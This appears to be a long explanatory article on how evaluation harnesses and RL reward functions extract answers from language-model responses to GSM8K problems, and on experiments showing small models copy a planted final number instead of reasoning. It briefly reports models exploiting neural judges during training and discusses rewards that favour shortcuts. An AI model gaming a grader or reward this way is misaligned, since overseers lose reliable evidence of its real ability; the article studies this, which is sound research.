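# How answer-extraction rules in evaluation harnesses can reward positional shortcuts

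## How a program turns a written response into a score

Software grades most of the mathematics tests that researchers give language models. This software, called an evaluation harness, sends benchmark questions to a model, extracts a short answer from each written response and computes a score. The response may run to several paragraphs, but the reference answer, or gold answer, is often a single number, so the harness uses an extraction rule to select the part of the response that counts as the answer. Many of these rules select by position, for instance by taking the last number in the text. Some language models also rely on position, copying the last number in their reasoning as their final answer. When a positional rule grades such a model, a high score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

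### One word problem, from prompt to score

Much of the research on this subject uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it. Paid writers composed the problems and their solutions in everyday language. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. Other workers then solved the problems again, and the researchers fixed or discarded those with conflicting answers. The researchers estimate that fewer than 2 percent still contain serious errors, so even a perfect solver might lose about a percentage point because of incorrect reference answers.

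In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints the worked solution, which halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get the gold answer, 72.

The harness first puts the question in a prompt. Commonly, it places eight solved examples before the question, which Wei, Wang and colleagues wrote by hand for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Each example works through the arithmetic and ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 11." Other prompts use an instruction instead. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), for example, instructs the model to end with "The final answer is" followed by the answer.

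The model then writes a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its final answer. For Natalia's clips it might write, "Half of 48 is 24, so she sold 24 clips in May. 48 + 24 = 72. The answer is 72." The scoring program has to pick one of the seven numbers in this text as the answer. A last-number rule picks the final 72. A delimiter rule looks for a specific marker that announces the final answer, such as `####`, `\boxed{}` or a set phrase, and finds nothing if the model didn't use that marker.

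The program next normalises the answer, because the same number can be written in many ways. The GSM8K grading code in XTuner, an open-source training library, deletes commas and dollar signs from the answer after `####`, then checks whether the remaining characters match the gold answer exactly. *EffGen* (2026), which tests small models as agents, instead rounds to two decimal places and accepts any difference below 0.01. If the gold answer is "72", a model that writes "72.00" is correct but would pass only under EffGen's comparison.

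A response scores 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The harness averages these scores over the test set and reports the result as accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) describes extraction as a second computation that begins after the model has finished. This computation doesn't use the model's weights, but its result affects the accuracy figure that people quote as the model's ability.

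### Why graders extract, and why the answer comes last

Human readers are too slow and too expensive to grade this many responses, although they could judge each one as a whole and would seldom be confused by a stray number. The full GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, and a developer may rerun it for every model, prompt and checkpoint. Training requires far more grading. The standard settings in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, call for 100,000 graded responses in a single run.

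Repeatability matters as much as saving computation. *Omni-R1* (2026) describes its grader as "deterministic and lightweight", meaning it always gives the same response the same score and needs little computation. Epoch AI's *GSM8K*, a reference page on the benchmark, says exact matching makes mistakes easy to diagnose and to compare across models.

Developers also expected rules to be harder to fool than a second neural network acting as judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) asks for the final answer in a designated format, such as a box, and calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its developers kept neural judges out of reasoning training because they had seen models exploit such judges in long runs. Persuasive prose cannot change how a program compares 62 with 72, but the program may still have picked the wrong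 number to compare.

The answer tends to come at the end because reasoning can help with an answer only if the reasoning comes first. A language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. Wei and colleagues had models give the answer before the reasoning, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning.

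Grading code builds on this convention. XTuner's grading code searches only the last 300 characters of a long response because, according to a comment in the code, searching very long text is slow and the answer "is usually at the end". The convention lowers scores when responses are cut off before they reach the answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, changing only the maximum response length. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2 percent of responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.55 percent. With 1,024 tokens, almost all responses finished and accuracy was 93.18 percent.

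### Committed answer, false credit and missed credit

Identifying a grader's mistakes requires a standard outside the grader. The standard here is the committed answer, which is the answer a careful human reader would say the response gives. If a model writes "This looks like 96 at first, but May was only half of April, so the total is 72", its committed answer is 72, since 72 replaces the initial 96.

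A program has no direct access to the answer a model commits to, so it has to approximate it. For multiple-choice questions, the extractor in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, scans backwards from the end of the response, so that the model's last choice overrides the options it considered earlier. This rule is a sensible guess about how people write, but it can go wrong in two directions.

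False credit occurs when a grader marks a response right although its committed answer is wrong or absent. If the gold answer is 72, a rule that takes the last number gives false credit to "The answer is 62, not 72." It also gives false credit to a response that is cut off halfway through its working if the last number happens to match the gold answer. Verma's companion book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), warns that a program that falls back on the last number will extract one from nearly every response, and that number may be an intermediate figure.

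Missed credit is the opposite error, in which the grader marks a response wrong even though its committed answer is right. For example, if the correct answer is 72, a last-number rule extracts 36 from "The answer is 72, or an average of 36 a month" and marks the response wrong. Delimiter rules also produce missed credit. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers a physics question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", but an extractor that reads only `\boxed{}` finds no answer.

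Neither term covers bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning, and called them false positives. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct responses from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, by hand and found two such cases. The grader had read both answers correctly. Better extraction can't fix this kind of error, because any check of the final answer alone would pass it.

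### When the score becomes a training signal

Besides measuring a finished model, a benchmark score can be used to train one, through a method that *Tulu 3* named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers questions whose answers a program can check, and a verifier, which can be a program or a model, decides whether each response earns reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded responses more likely. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response earns 10 points and an incorrect one earns 0, and in either case training subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

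A mark of 10 or 0 carries little information until there is something to compare it with. A right answer to an easy question should count for less than a right answer to a hard one. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a separate network to estimate how well the model ought to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops that network and compares the model with itself. For each question the model writes a group of responses, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the calculation for response *i*, where *R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

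$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a response more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose the model writes four responses about Natalia's clips and the verifier accepts one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more likely, while the other three each have an advantage of about −0.58 and become less likely. If the verifier accepts all four or none, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

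This formula uses only the verifier's score. If the accepted response had been "The answer is 62, not 72", it would have received the same +1.73 as a response that actually answered 72, and a correct response that the extractor failed to read would have received −0.58. Every token in a response also gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a faulty one, because the verifier's score doesn't identify which part of the text was responsible for the result.

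Benchmarks and training often share the same extraction logic. For its GSM8K reward, *Tulu 3* takes the training problems, adds the same eight solved examples that it uses in evaluation, extracts the final number from each response and compares it with the gold answer. Its smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on the GSM8K test after a training mix that included this reward. Better arithmetic would produce such a rise, but so would a growing tendency to end responses with the number that the rule extracts. When the reward and the metric use the same rule, the score alone doesn't show which one caused it. The logic isn't always shared, however. Lyu points out that evaluation and training code each come with their own extractors, which may disagree about the same response.

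### Two questions about position

The grader may select text by its position in the response rather than by whether it is the answer, and the model may write its answer by copying whatever appears in a particular position.

The first part concerns software, and inspecting the code or regrading stored responses can settle it. The second concerns what happens inside the model at the readout, the step that turns a finished chain of thought into a final answer. A model may take the readout shortcut, copying the number in the trailing position whether or not the earlier reasoning supports it. The two parts are independent, because a positional grader can take points from a model that never copies, and a model that always copies can still put its answer in a box.

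Scores on ordinary problems do not reveal the shortcut, because it usually gives the correct answer there. In all three sample solutions printed by Cobbe and colleagues, the last step of the working produces the answer and a closing line repeats it. A model that has learned to repeat the latest number will be right whenever its working is right, and its text will look the same as that of a model that uses all of the working. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by planting a wrong number just before the answer.

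They mostly do so on GSM8K, although it no longer separates the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K among the tests on which the best scores have passed 90 percent. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80 percent of the problems. Qwen3-8B, which scored 93.18 percent in Verma's test, has less than a millionth as many.

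GSM8K remains the standard test bed for small models and open training code. *PreFT* (2026), a study of more efficient fine-tuning, chose it because it was simple enough for the size of its models, and also trained on it using GRPO with four responses per question. XTuner includes a ready-made GSM8K grader. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) still scores it by taking the final number in the response and requiring an exact match. GSM8K's short solutions and single-number answers also suit experiments on copying, since a researcher can change one number and immediately see whether the answer changes to match.

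## What extraction code selects and when it gives false credit

Several open-source training libraries publish the functions that turn a GSM8K response into a reward, so anyone can check which characters count as the answer. Oumi adapted its function from Bytedance's verl library, and XTuner's extraction code matches it almost line for line. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, instead takes the answer from an answer tag.

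### The strict and flexible rules in training code

XTuner and Oumi both offer a strict rule and a flexible one. The strict rule looks for four hash marks and a space, followed by an optional minus sign and an unbroken run of digits, periods and commas. If a response contains several such strings, the code keeps the last one. It then deletes the commas and checks whether the result exactly matches the gold answer. A response without the marker gets no credit, even if it states the correct answer in prose.

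The pattern requires the number to start right after the space, so `#### $21` yields no answer. The code later deletes dollar signs from the extracted text, but this has no effect because the pattern never captures one. The pattern does capture a final period, so `#### 21.` yields "21.", which fails to match "21".

The flexible rule collects every run of digits, periods and commas in the text and takes the last one that isn't a lone period. This is usually the last number, but two flaws can make the rule reject correct answers. In "Mike pays 21 dollars in total, as agreed", it extracts the comma instead of 21, because the code doesn't skip lone commas. It also keeps commas inside numbers, while Oumi strips them from the gold answers when it prepares the data, so a correct "1,200" fails to match "1200".

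Both libraries use the strict rule by default. Oumi lets the user switch to the flexible rule, but XTuner's built-in grader never uses it because the reward function calls the extractor without choosing a rule. A developer who trains with either library's defaults is therefore not using a last-number rule, whereas *Tulu 3* extracted the final number.

XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of a response, while Oumi searches the whole response. The comment that gives speed as the reason for this cutoff also calls it "a safe approximation for 300 tokens", but a token usually covers several characters, so 300 characters is much shorter than 300 tokens. If a model writes `#### 21` and then checks its work for 400 characters, XTuner discards the marker before searching and gives no reward, while Oumi finds the 21. The cutoff makes the reward depend partly on position, because the marker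 counts only if it is near the end.

Both functions also have a setting that gives partial reward to a wrong answer in the right format. It is zero by default, but in verl's *GSM8K Example* a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one 0.1 and a missing one 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so even a reward of 0.1 can produce a large advantage. If a model writes four responses, all wrong, and only one has the marker, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. The marked response gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a lone correct response would get in a group scored 1 or 0. On questions that the model can't yet solve, this setting would teach it to write the marker with any number.

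PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.gsm8k* shows a reward with more parts. The function parses the whole response as XML, a format that encloses text in paired tags, and takes the contents of the answer tag. An exact match earns 60 points plus another 20. Any response with the gold answer inside the tag, including an exact match, earns 10. Two further awards of 5 points are meant for format, but every response gets them because the function wraps the tag contents in a one-item list and then checks that the list has one item. An exact match therefore scores 100, a tag that contains the gold answer among other text scores 20, and everything else scores 10.

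The 10 points for containment can give a little false credit. If the gold answer is 21, a tag containing "10 or 21" or "210" earns them because both include the characters "21". The XML parser can also deny credit for a correct answer. A less-than sign in the reasoning, as in "3 < 7", makes the parse fail, and the function then treats the answer as empty.

### The filters in lm-evaluation-harness

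EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, the program behind many published benchmark scores. The harness's *Filters* documentation page describes extraction as a separate stage between the model's output and the scorer. A task can run several filters over the same outputs, and the results table gives each filter its own row. Two people can therefore correctly report different GSM8K accuracies from the same run.

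The standard GSM8K task has two filters, strict-match and flexible-extract. Lyu, who copied the extractors from a fixed version of the harness, records that strict-match takes the first number after `####`, while flexible-extract takes the last run of digits. When a filter finds nothing, it returns "[invalid]", which matches no gold answer. The training libraries XTuner and Oumi instead take the last number marked with `####`. If a model writes `#### 21`, then changes its answer and ends with `#### 10`, strict-match extracts 21 and the training libraries extract 10. If the gold answer is 21, strict-match gives false credit, because the model's final answer is 10.

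Filters with the same name can use different patterns. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that in lm-evaluation-harness's chain-of-thought version of GSM8K, strict-match requires the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number. The harness's documentation includes two forms of this pattern. One accepts any run of digits, periods and commas, so it would pick up the period at the end of a sentence. The other excludes that period by requiring the run to end in a digit. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* recommends the GSM8K file as a model for new generative tasks, so such details could spread to other benchmarks.

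### One problem under four rules

Suppose a question asks how much Mike pays to rent a bicycle at $3 a day for 7 days. The gold answer is 21. One response multiplies correctly but mentions the rate and the number of days after the answer. Another adds instead of multiplying, then mentions the correct product in passing. The table shows the result of applying four rules to each response. The last rule gives credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response.

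| Response | Last number | Number after `####` | Answer tag | Gold found anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike pays $21, at $3 a day for 7 days" | Reads 7: missed credit | Finds nothing: missed credit | Finds nothing: missed credit | Finds 21: correct |
| "3 + 7 = 10, so Mike pays $10. Multiplying would have given 21 instead." | Reads 21: false credit | Finds nothing: correctly gives no credit | Finds nothing: correctly gives no credit | Finds 21: false credit |

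The last-number rule misgrades both responses, giving false credit to one and denying deserved credit to the other, though a person could easily grade either. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) found that the harness's last-number extraction failed most often on responses like the first, where a model states its answer in a sentence and then adds extraneous information. It also found cases where the program extracted the right number but rejected "24.0" because the gold answer was "24".

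The two delimiter rules give neither response credit. This is the correct grade for the $10 response only by luck, because neither rule extracts its answer. If each response ended with its final answer after `####`, the marker rule would grade both correctly, and so would the last-number rule, since the marked answer would also be the last number. Much of the apparent reliability of last-number extraction may come from prompts that make models end their responses this way.

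The arrangement fails when a model adds something after the marked answer. *vSkipper* (2026), a study of speeding up models by skipping some of their layers, describes a model that writes `#### 594` and, on the next line, "Confidence: 95%". Flexible-extract returns 95. Strict-match correctly returns 594, but it returns "[invalid]" for `#### $21`, for the same reason as the training code.

Searching for the gold answer anywhere in the text gives credit to the first Mike response, but also to the second and to any response that lists enough numbers. The rule still appeals to developers because models differ in how closely they follow a format. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, gives both a strict GSM8K score and a loose one, a substring match that counts a response as right if it contains the gold answer. The developers used the loose score because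 Gemma 3, a family of Google models, did badly under the strict one. Their parser also tries several patterns in order, including hash marks, "ANSWER:" and "answer is", and searches for a number from the end of the text only if those fail.

A fallback of this kind combines the weaknesses of its parts, since it handles responses with a clear marker carefully but applies the last-number rule to the rest. *What Broke & Why* recommends dropping the fallback. Its grader reads only the box, scores a missing or malformed box as unparseable, and uses math_verify, a checking library, to match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. The extraction rate falls, but developers can see how many responses were malformed or cut off.

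### When the model starts another question

A language model doesn't always stop after answering. Many GSM8K prompts contain solved examples that repeat a pattern of question and answer, and a model may continue the pattern. After finding that Mike pays $21, it might invent a question about Sara, who buys 4 pens at $2 each, and finish with `#### 8`. A rule that keeps the last number, or the last marked number, then extracts 8, the answer to Sara's question. The harness's strict-match filter keeps the first marked number, so it still extracts 21 if the model marked it.

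Run-ons of this kind should mostly cause missed credit. For a run-on to earn false credit, the invented question must have the same answer as the real one, or at least end on the same number, which should happen only occasionally.

The usual remedy is a stop string, which is text that ends generation when the model writes it. In the sample GSM8K task in lm-evaluation-harness's *Your First Task*, a blank line ends the response. This prevents many run-ons, but if a model puts blank lines between its steps, it would cut the response off after the first paragraph, and a last-number rule would then take an intermediate figure as the answer.

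An older version of the harness stopped generation at "Question:" and at any colon. In 2024, ArkaAbacus, a user of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, pointed out in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* that Llama 3 models sometimes write a colon in the middle of their reasoning. One response ended at "First, find out how many jello cups Greg needs", before any arithmetic. Removing the colon from the list of stop strings raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8 to 90.9 percent and that of Smaug, a model derived from Llama 3, from 67.8 to 88.9 percent. The leaderboard's maintainers already knew of the problem but had frozen the code for a year so that every model would face the same setup. They argued that the overall ranking should therefore be fair. But the same setup treats models differently if only some of them use colons, as the gains of 5 and 21 points show.

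### When a rule favours the shortcut

A grader that makes mistakes does not necessarily reward copying. To see when it would, let *r* be a response, *g* the gold answer and *e* the extraction rule. In the simplest case the reward is

$$R(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e(r) = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Now compare a model that uses the readout shortcut, *S*, with one that draws its answer from the whole chain of thought, *T*. For each model, let *A* be the share of responses whose committed answer is right, *F* the share that receive false credit and *M* the share that suffer missed credit. The average reward is *A* + *F* − *M*, so the shortcut's advantage in reward is

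$$(A_S - A_T) + (F_S - F_T) - (M_S - M_T).$$

The extraction rule affects only the second and third terms. If it misreads both models' answers equally often, its errors cancel, however many there are. It favours the shortcut only if it gives the copying model more false credit or marks more correct answers wrong for the reasoning model.

An extraction rule can favor a positional shortcut without giving any false credit. For example, a reasoning model and a copying model might both commit to the right answer 80 percent of the time. If the reasoning model often adds a check after its answer, a last-number rule might misread correct answers in 8 percent of its responses. The reasoning model would then score 72 and the copying model 80. Training on that reward would discourage the check. A delimiter rule that read the marked answer would remove the difference.

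When the working ends with its own result, as in "3 × 7 = 21", a model that copies the result and a model that reasons to it both answer 21, so no extraction rule can distinguish them. Asking for a delimiter, such as a box, doesn't help because both models would put 21 inside it.

The copying model and the reasoning model give different answers when the last number in the working isn't the result. If the working ends "so the total is 21 for the 7 days", the copying model answers 7 and the reasoning model answers 21, so both rules reward the reasoning model. The copying model gets the reward instead only when the gold answer comes last in working that supports a different answer. For example, if the working is "3 + 7 = 10, though multiplying would give 21" and the gold answer is 21, the copying model answers 21 and is rewarded, while the reasoning model follows the faulty working and answers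 10. The extractor has made no error here, because 21 is the copying model's actual answer. The gain belongs to *A*, and better extraction would not remove it.

Training can favour a shortcut over solving the problem even when the verifier rewards both equally, if the shortcut incurs smaller penalties. None of the three GSM8K reward functions penalises length, but a limit on response length penalises long answers indirectly, and many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Copying can therefore score higher overall if it needs fewer tokens or a smaller change to the model. The extractor's code doesn't show these penalties.

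Extraction code contains no information about how often a model writes responses that the rule misreads. In *vSkipper*, strict-match could not use 271 of the unmodified model's responses (20.5 percent), while flexible-extract misread none of them. With the modified model, which added a confidence line, flexible-extract was the rule that misread responses. As a result, the modification lowered measured accuracy by 5.53 percentage points under flexible-extract and raised it by 5.31 under strict-match. When the researchers used strict-match wherever it found an answer and flexible-extract elsewhere, measured accuracy fell by 3.26 points.

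## Experiments that change the last number before the answer

Ordinary GSM8K scores don't reveal the readout shortcut, so Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested for it by changing the last number before the answer. The experiments used three small instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow requests: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. When the text presented a new wrong number as the answer, Qwen and Llama usually output that number, even if the correct result came just before it. The wording around the number mattered as well as its position.

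### How the prefix experiments work

Liu used the first 500 problems of the GSM8K test set. Without any intervention, Qwen solved 335 of them (67.0 percent), Llama 228 (45.6 percent) and Gemma 331 (66.2 percent). Most of the experiments used only the problems that the model being tested had solved.

For each problem, Liu edits a finished chain of thought, inserts it into the conversation as if the model had just written it, and adds the `####` marker. The model then continues from there, always picking the most probable next token. It can write at most 32 tokens, so it has to answer almost immediately. Only the inserted text changes across conditions.

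This procedure isolates the readout, so it can't show whether a model calculates while it writes the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested that separately on a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, by stopping it partway through its own reasoning and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 2 percent after one step, 27 percent after three and 56 percent after the whole chain. Writing the steps therefore helps the model reach an answer, even if the readout later doesn't use them.

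### Corrupting the steps and the answer separately

To corrupt a number, Liu raises or lowers it by 30 percent, rounding the change down to a whole number but never below 1. In the problem about Natalia's clips, 48 could become 62, 24 could become 17 and the gold answer, 72, could become 93. The table illustrates each of Liu's conditions with that problem and gives the percentage of correct answers across all problems tested under that condition. The number of problems varies slightly between rows because Liu dropped some that didn't suit a particular edit.

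| Text before `####` | How the clips example might end | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | "48 + 24 = 72" | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, gold answer kept | "62 + 17 = 72" | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer | "62 + 17 = 93" | 7.9 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | "48 + 24 = 93" | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, no answer | "so she sold 24 clips in May." | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
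| Correct steps, no answer, closing sentence | "The answer is determined by the steps above." | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| No reasoning | (nothing) | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

When every number except the gold answer was corrupted, Qwen lost nothing, Llama lost half a percentage point and Gemma lost 2.4 points. Corrupting the gold answer as well lowered Qwen's score by another 92.1 points, Llama's by 87.5 and Gemma's by 54.3. At the readout, the presence of the right answer mattered far more than whether the arithmetic leading to it made sense.

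Qwen and Llama were already close to 100 percent with the gold answer in place, so correct steps had little room to improve their scores. Liu therefore repeated the comparison with the base version of Qwen, which has not been instruction-tuned. It scored 73.5 percent with wrong steps and the gold answer, and 75.5 percent with the original reasoning. The correct steps added 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to 6.

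These comparisons don't establish that the models copy by position. Keeping the gold answer leaves it wherever it appeared in the reasoning, so a model that recognised the correct answer anywhere in the text would produce the same result. An experiment needs to put a wrong number in the last position to separate these explanations.

### How copying can mask arithmetic

When Liu kept the steps correct but replaced the gold answer with a wrong number, accuracy was about as low as when every number was wrong. Qwen gave the planted number 92.4 percent of the time, Llama 91.1 percent and Gemma 57.4 percent. The models may repeat the planted number because they can't do the last calculation themselves.

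Liu tested this by cutting the reasoning off at the sentence before the gold answer first appeared, which kept about 79 percent of the text. In the clips example, the remaining text would include Natalia's May sales of 24 clips but not the sum 48 + 24. Qwen answered 39.9 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 7.6 percent when a wrong answer followed the same steps. On roughly a third of the problems, Qwen could apparently finish the calculation but gave the planted number when there was one. Accuracy rose by 10 points for Llama and 5 for Gemma.

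Given only the question and no reasoning, Qwen scored just 10.6 percent, so the remaining steps must have contributed about 29 points. But most of the arithmetic it recovered was simple. In 237 of Qwen's 308 problems, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the gold answer. Qwen solved 45.1 percent of these and 22.5 percent of the others, so about 87 percent of its correct answers came from problems one operation from completion.

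The shortened text still contains a last number, such as the 24 in the clips example, and a model could copy that instead of calculating. The 39.9 percent may therefore understate what Qwen can do. To check whether the abrupt ending mattered, Liu also added a closing sentence without a number. Qwen's and Llama's scores changed little, but Gemma's rose by 15 points, so its answers seem to depend more on how the text ends. Liu doesn't claim to know whether copying suppresses the calculation or produces an answer before the calculation can affect it.

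Garcia found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. On 500 problems, Garcia kept the correct steps but changed the last sentence to "The answer is" followed by a wrong number. The model gave the wrong number 63 percent of the time and the correct one 28 percent. On 200 problems, it scored 58 percent with no answer sentence, but gave the wrong number 87 percent of the time with a more strongly worded wrong ending.

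However, Garcia's model was less likely to follow a wrong answer sentence when the steps before it were correct. In a further test on 300 problems, it did so 56 percent of the time with correct steps and 95 percent with wrong ones. Correct steps helped Liu's models almost not at all in the comparable conditions. Model size may explain part of the difference, and so may the editing. Liu replaced every occurrence of the gold answer, while Garcia changed only the final sentence, so the correct result could still appear in the calculation just above it.

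### Adding a wrong number after the right one

Liu's distractor experiment leaves the correct answer in the text and adds a wrong one after it. In one example, the gold answer is 72 and the added sentence is "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen answers 45. The other steps are in random order, but the step with the correct answer comes directly before the added sentence.

When the distractor differed from the gold answer by 1, Qwen copied it 94.9 percent of the time and Llama 94.7 percent. When the distractor was a random number with as many digits as the gold answer, the rates were 88.1 percent for Qwen and 87.2 percent for Llama. Liu had decided in advance that a rate above 70 percent would rule out the idea that the models mainly look for the correct answer, and all four rates were higher than that.

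The number in an added sentence seems to affect a model's answer beyond any disruption the sentence itself causes. A sentence without a number did lower Qwen's accuracy from 100 to 78.2 percent, though it barely affected Llama. But disruption of that kind should produce a variety of wrong answers, and with distractors that were off by 1, every answer Qwen gave was either the distractor or the gold answer. Repeating the gold answer instead of adding a wrong number left accuracy at 100 percent for Qwen and 99.6 percent for Llama.

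Gemma behaved differently, but the evidence is weaker because it gave the correct answer from the unaltered text only 58.6 percent of the time, below the 80 percent that Liu required for inclusion in the main results. On a usable subset of 196 problems, it copied the off-by-1 distractor 19.4 percent of the time and the random one 11.7 percent. Its rate was higher in the earlier experiment, where it gave the planted number 57.4 percent of the time, but the gold answer was missing from that text. Gemma may be less likely to copy a wrong number mainly when a better one appears nearby.

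The distractors in these tests were new numbers, whereas the stray number at the end of a real response is often a subtotal or a quantity from the question. Liu also tested distractors that were intermediate results from the same reasoning. Qwen still copied them 86 percent of the time, but Llama copied them only 25 percent of the time and gave the gold answer 74.5 percent of the time. The high copying rate for new numbers therefore overstates how often a repeated subtotal would mislead Llama.

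Copying did not depend on the `####` marker. Liu replaced it with three invented markers, including `[ANSWER]`. Qwen copied the distractor 99.5 percent of the time with each marker, and Llama did so between 90.5 and 100 percent of the time. Changing the delimiter that a grader requires would probably not stop the copying.

### Position matters, but so does wording

Liu took problems with at least five steps, shuffled the steps and varied the position of the one containing the correct answer. With that step at the front, Qwen scored 61.4 percent. Its accuracy rose slowly to 68.5 percent as the step moved three-quarters of the way through the text, then jumped to 99.2 percent when the step came last. Llama scored 66.7 percent with the step at the front, 76.7 percent at the three-quarter point and 96.3 percent at the end. A general preference for recent text would produce a smoother rise, so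 the final position appears to have an effect of its own.

Gemma showed no steady trend across all its problems. On the problems where it gave usable answers, it scored 73.5 percent with the answer step at the front and 94.9 percent with it at the end.

The scores for the front position don't fit the simplest version of the shortcut. When the answer step comes first, the last number in the text belongs to another step. A model that always copied the last number would get almost all of these problems wrong, but Qwen and Llama got more than 60 percent right.

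Liu's wording experiment helps explain this. It keeps the same wrong number, *X*, in the final position but changes the words around it. The table gives the percentage of responses that copied *X* and the percentage that gave the gold answer.

| Added text | Qwen copies *X* | Qwen gives gold | Llama copies *X* | Llama gives gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the answer is *X*" | 89.3 | 10.7 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
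| "actually it should be *X*" | 77.0 | 11.0 | 84.6 | 13.7 |
| *X* alone | 44.8 | 54.9 | 26.0 | 70.9 |
| "Note: *X*" | 20.6 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 65.2 |

Both models usually copied the number when it was worded as an answer or a correction, and usually gave the gold answer when the number stood alone or followed "Note:". The shortcut thus depends on answer-like wording as well as position. In a shuffled chain that ends "so she sold 24 clips in May", the 24 comes last but isn't worded as the answer to the problem.

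The wording of a wrong answer isn't sufficient to make a model follow it either. Garcia tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 problems, moving a wrong answer from the end of the reasoning to a header before the question. The model followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time when it came last and 2 percent when it was in the header.

This makes the models more selective than a last-number rule, which would extract *X* from all four endings in the table. If the working ended "so the total is 21 for the 7 days", Qwen and Llama might well answer 21 rather than 7, because "for the 7 days" doesn't present 7 as an answer, although Liu didn't test that exact wording. The ending "3 + 7 = 10, though multiplying would give 21" is more likely to mislead them, because it presents 21 as a result, much as "actually it should be *X*" does. A model might copy 21 without following the calculation before it.

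### Which parts of the models support copying

Liu also looked for the components that carry the answer from the reasoning to the final output. Attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to the token the model is currently processing. Liu ranked them by how strongly they connected the last token before the answer to the gold answer in the reasoning. Liu then disabled the highest-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero and tested the models on different problems.

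Disabling five heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 99 to 79 percent, while disabling random sets of five had no effect. The same intervention had no effect on Qwen, which still scored 85.5 percent without its top 14 heads but fell to 22.0 percent without its top 20. When Liu disabled Gemma's top five heads, its accuracy fell by 4.9 points, but disabling a single head outside that group lowered it by 19.4 points. In Gemma, how strongly a head is connected to the answer is evidently a poor guide to its importance.

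Setting a head to zero can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use, which may cause some of the accuracy loss. Liu repeated the tests with each head's average output in place of zero. Llama's largest loss shrank to 6.5 points, and the effect of Gemma's single head almost vanished. Disabling 20 heads still lowered Qwen's accuracy by 33.5 points and Gemma's by 52. Particular heads seem to help the models retrieve an answer from the text, but the evidence that Llama relies mainly on five of them is weaker. The tests measured accuracy when the correct answer was available, so they don't show that the same heads make a model copy a wrong one.

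Base models also copy distractors, so the copying does not come only from instruction tuning. Base Qwen copied them 71.5 percent of the time and base Gemma 30.0 percent. Base Llama rarely answered in the required form until Liu gave it four solved examples. It then copied distractors 89.0 percent of the time, but the examples may have taught it the format, the copying or both.

### Replications on other problems

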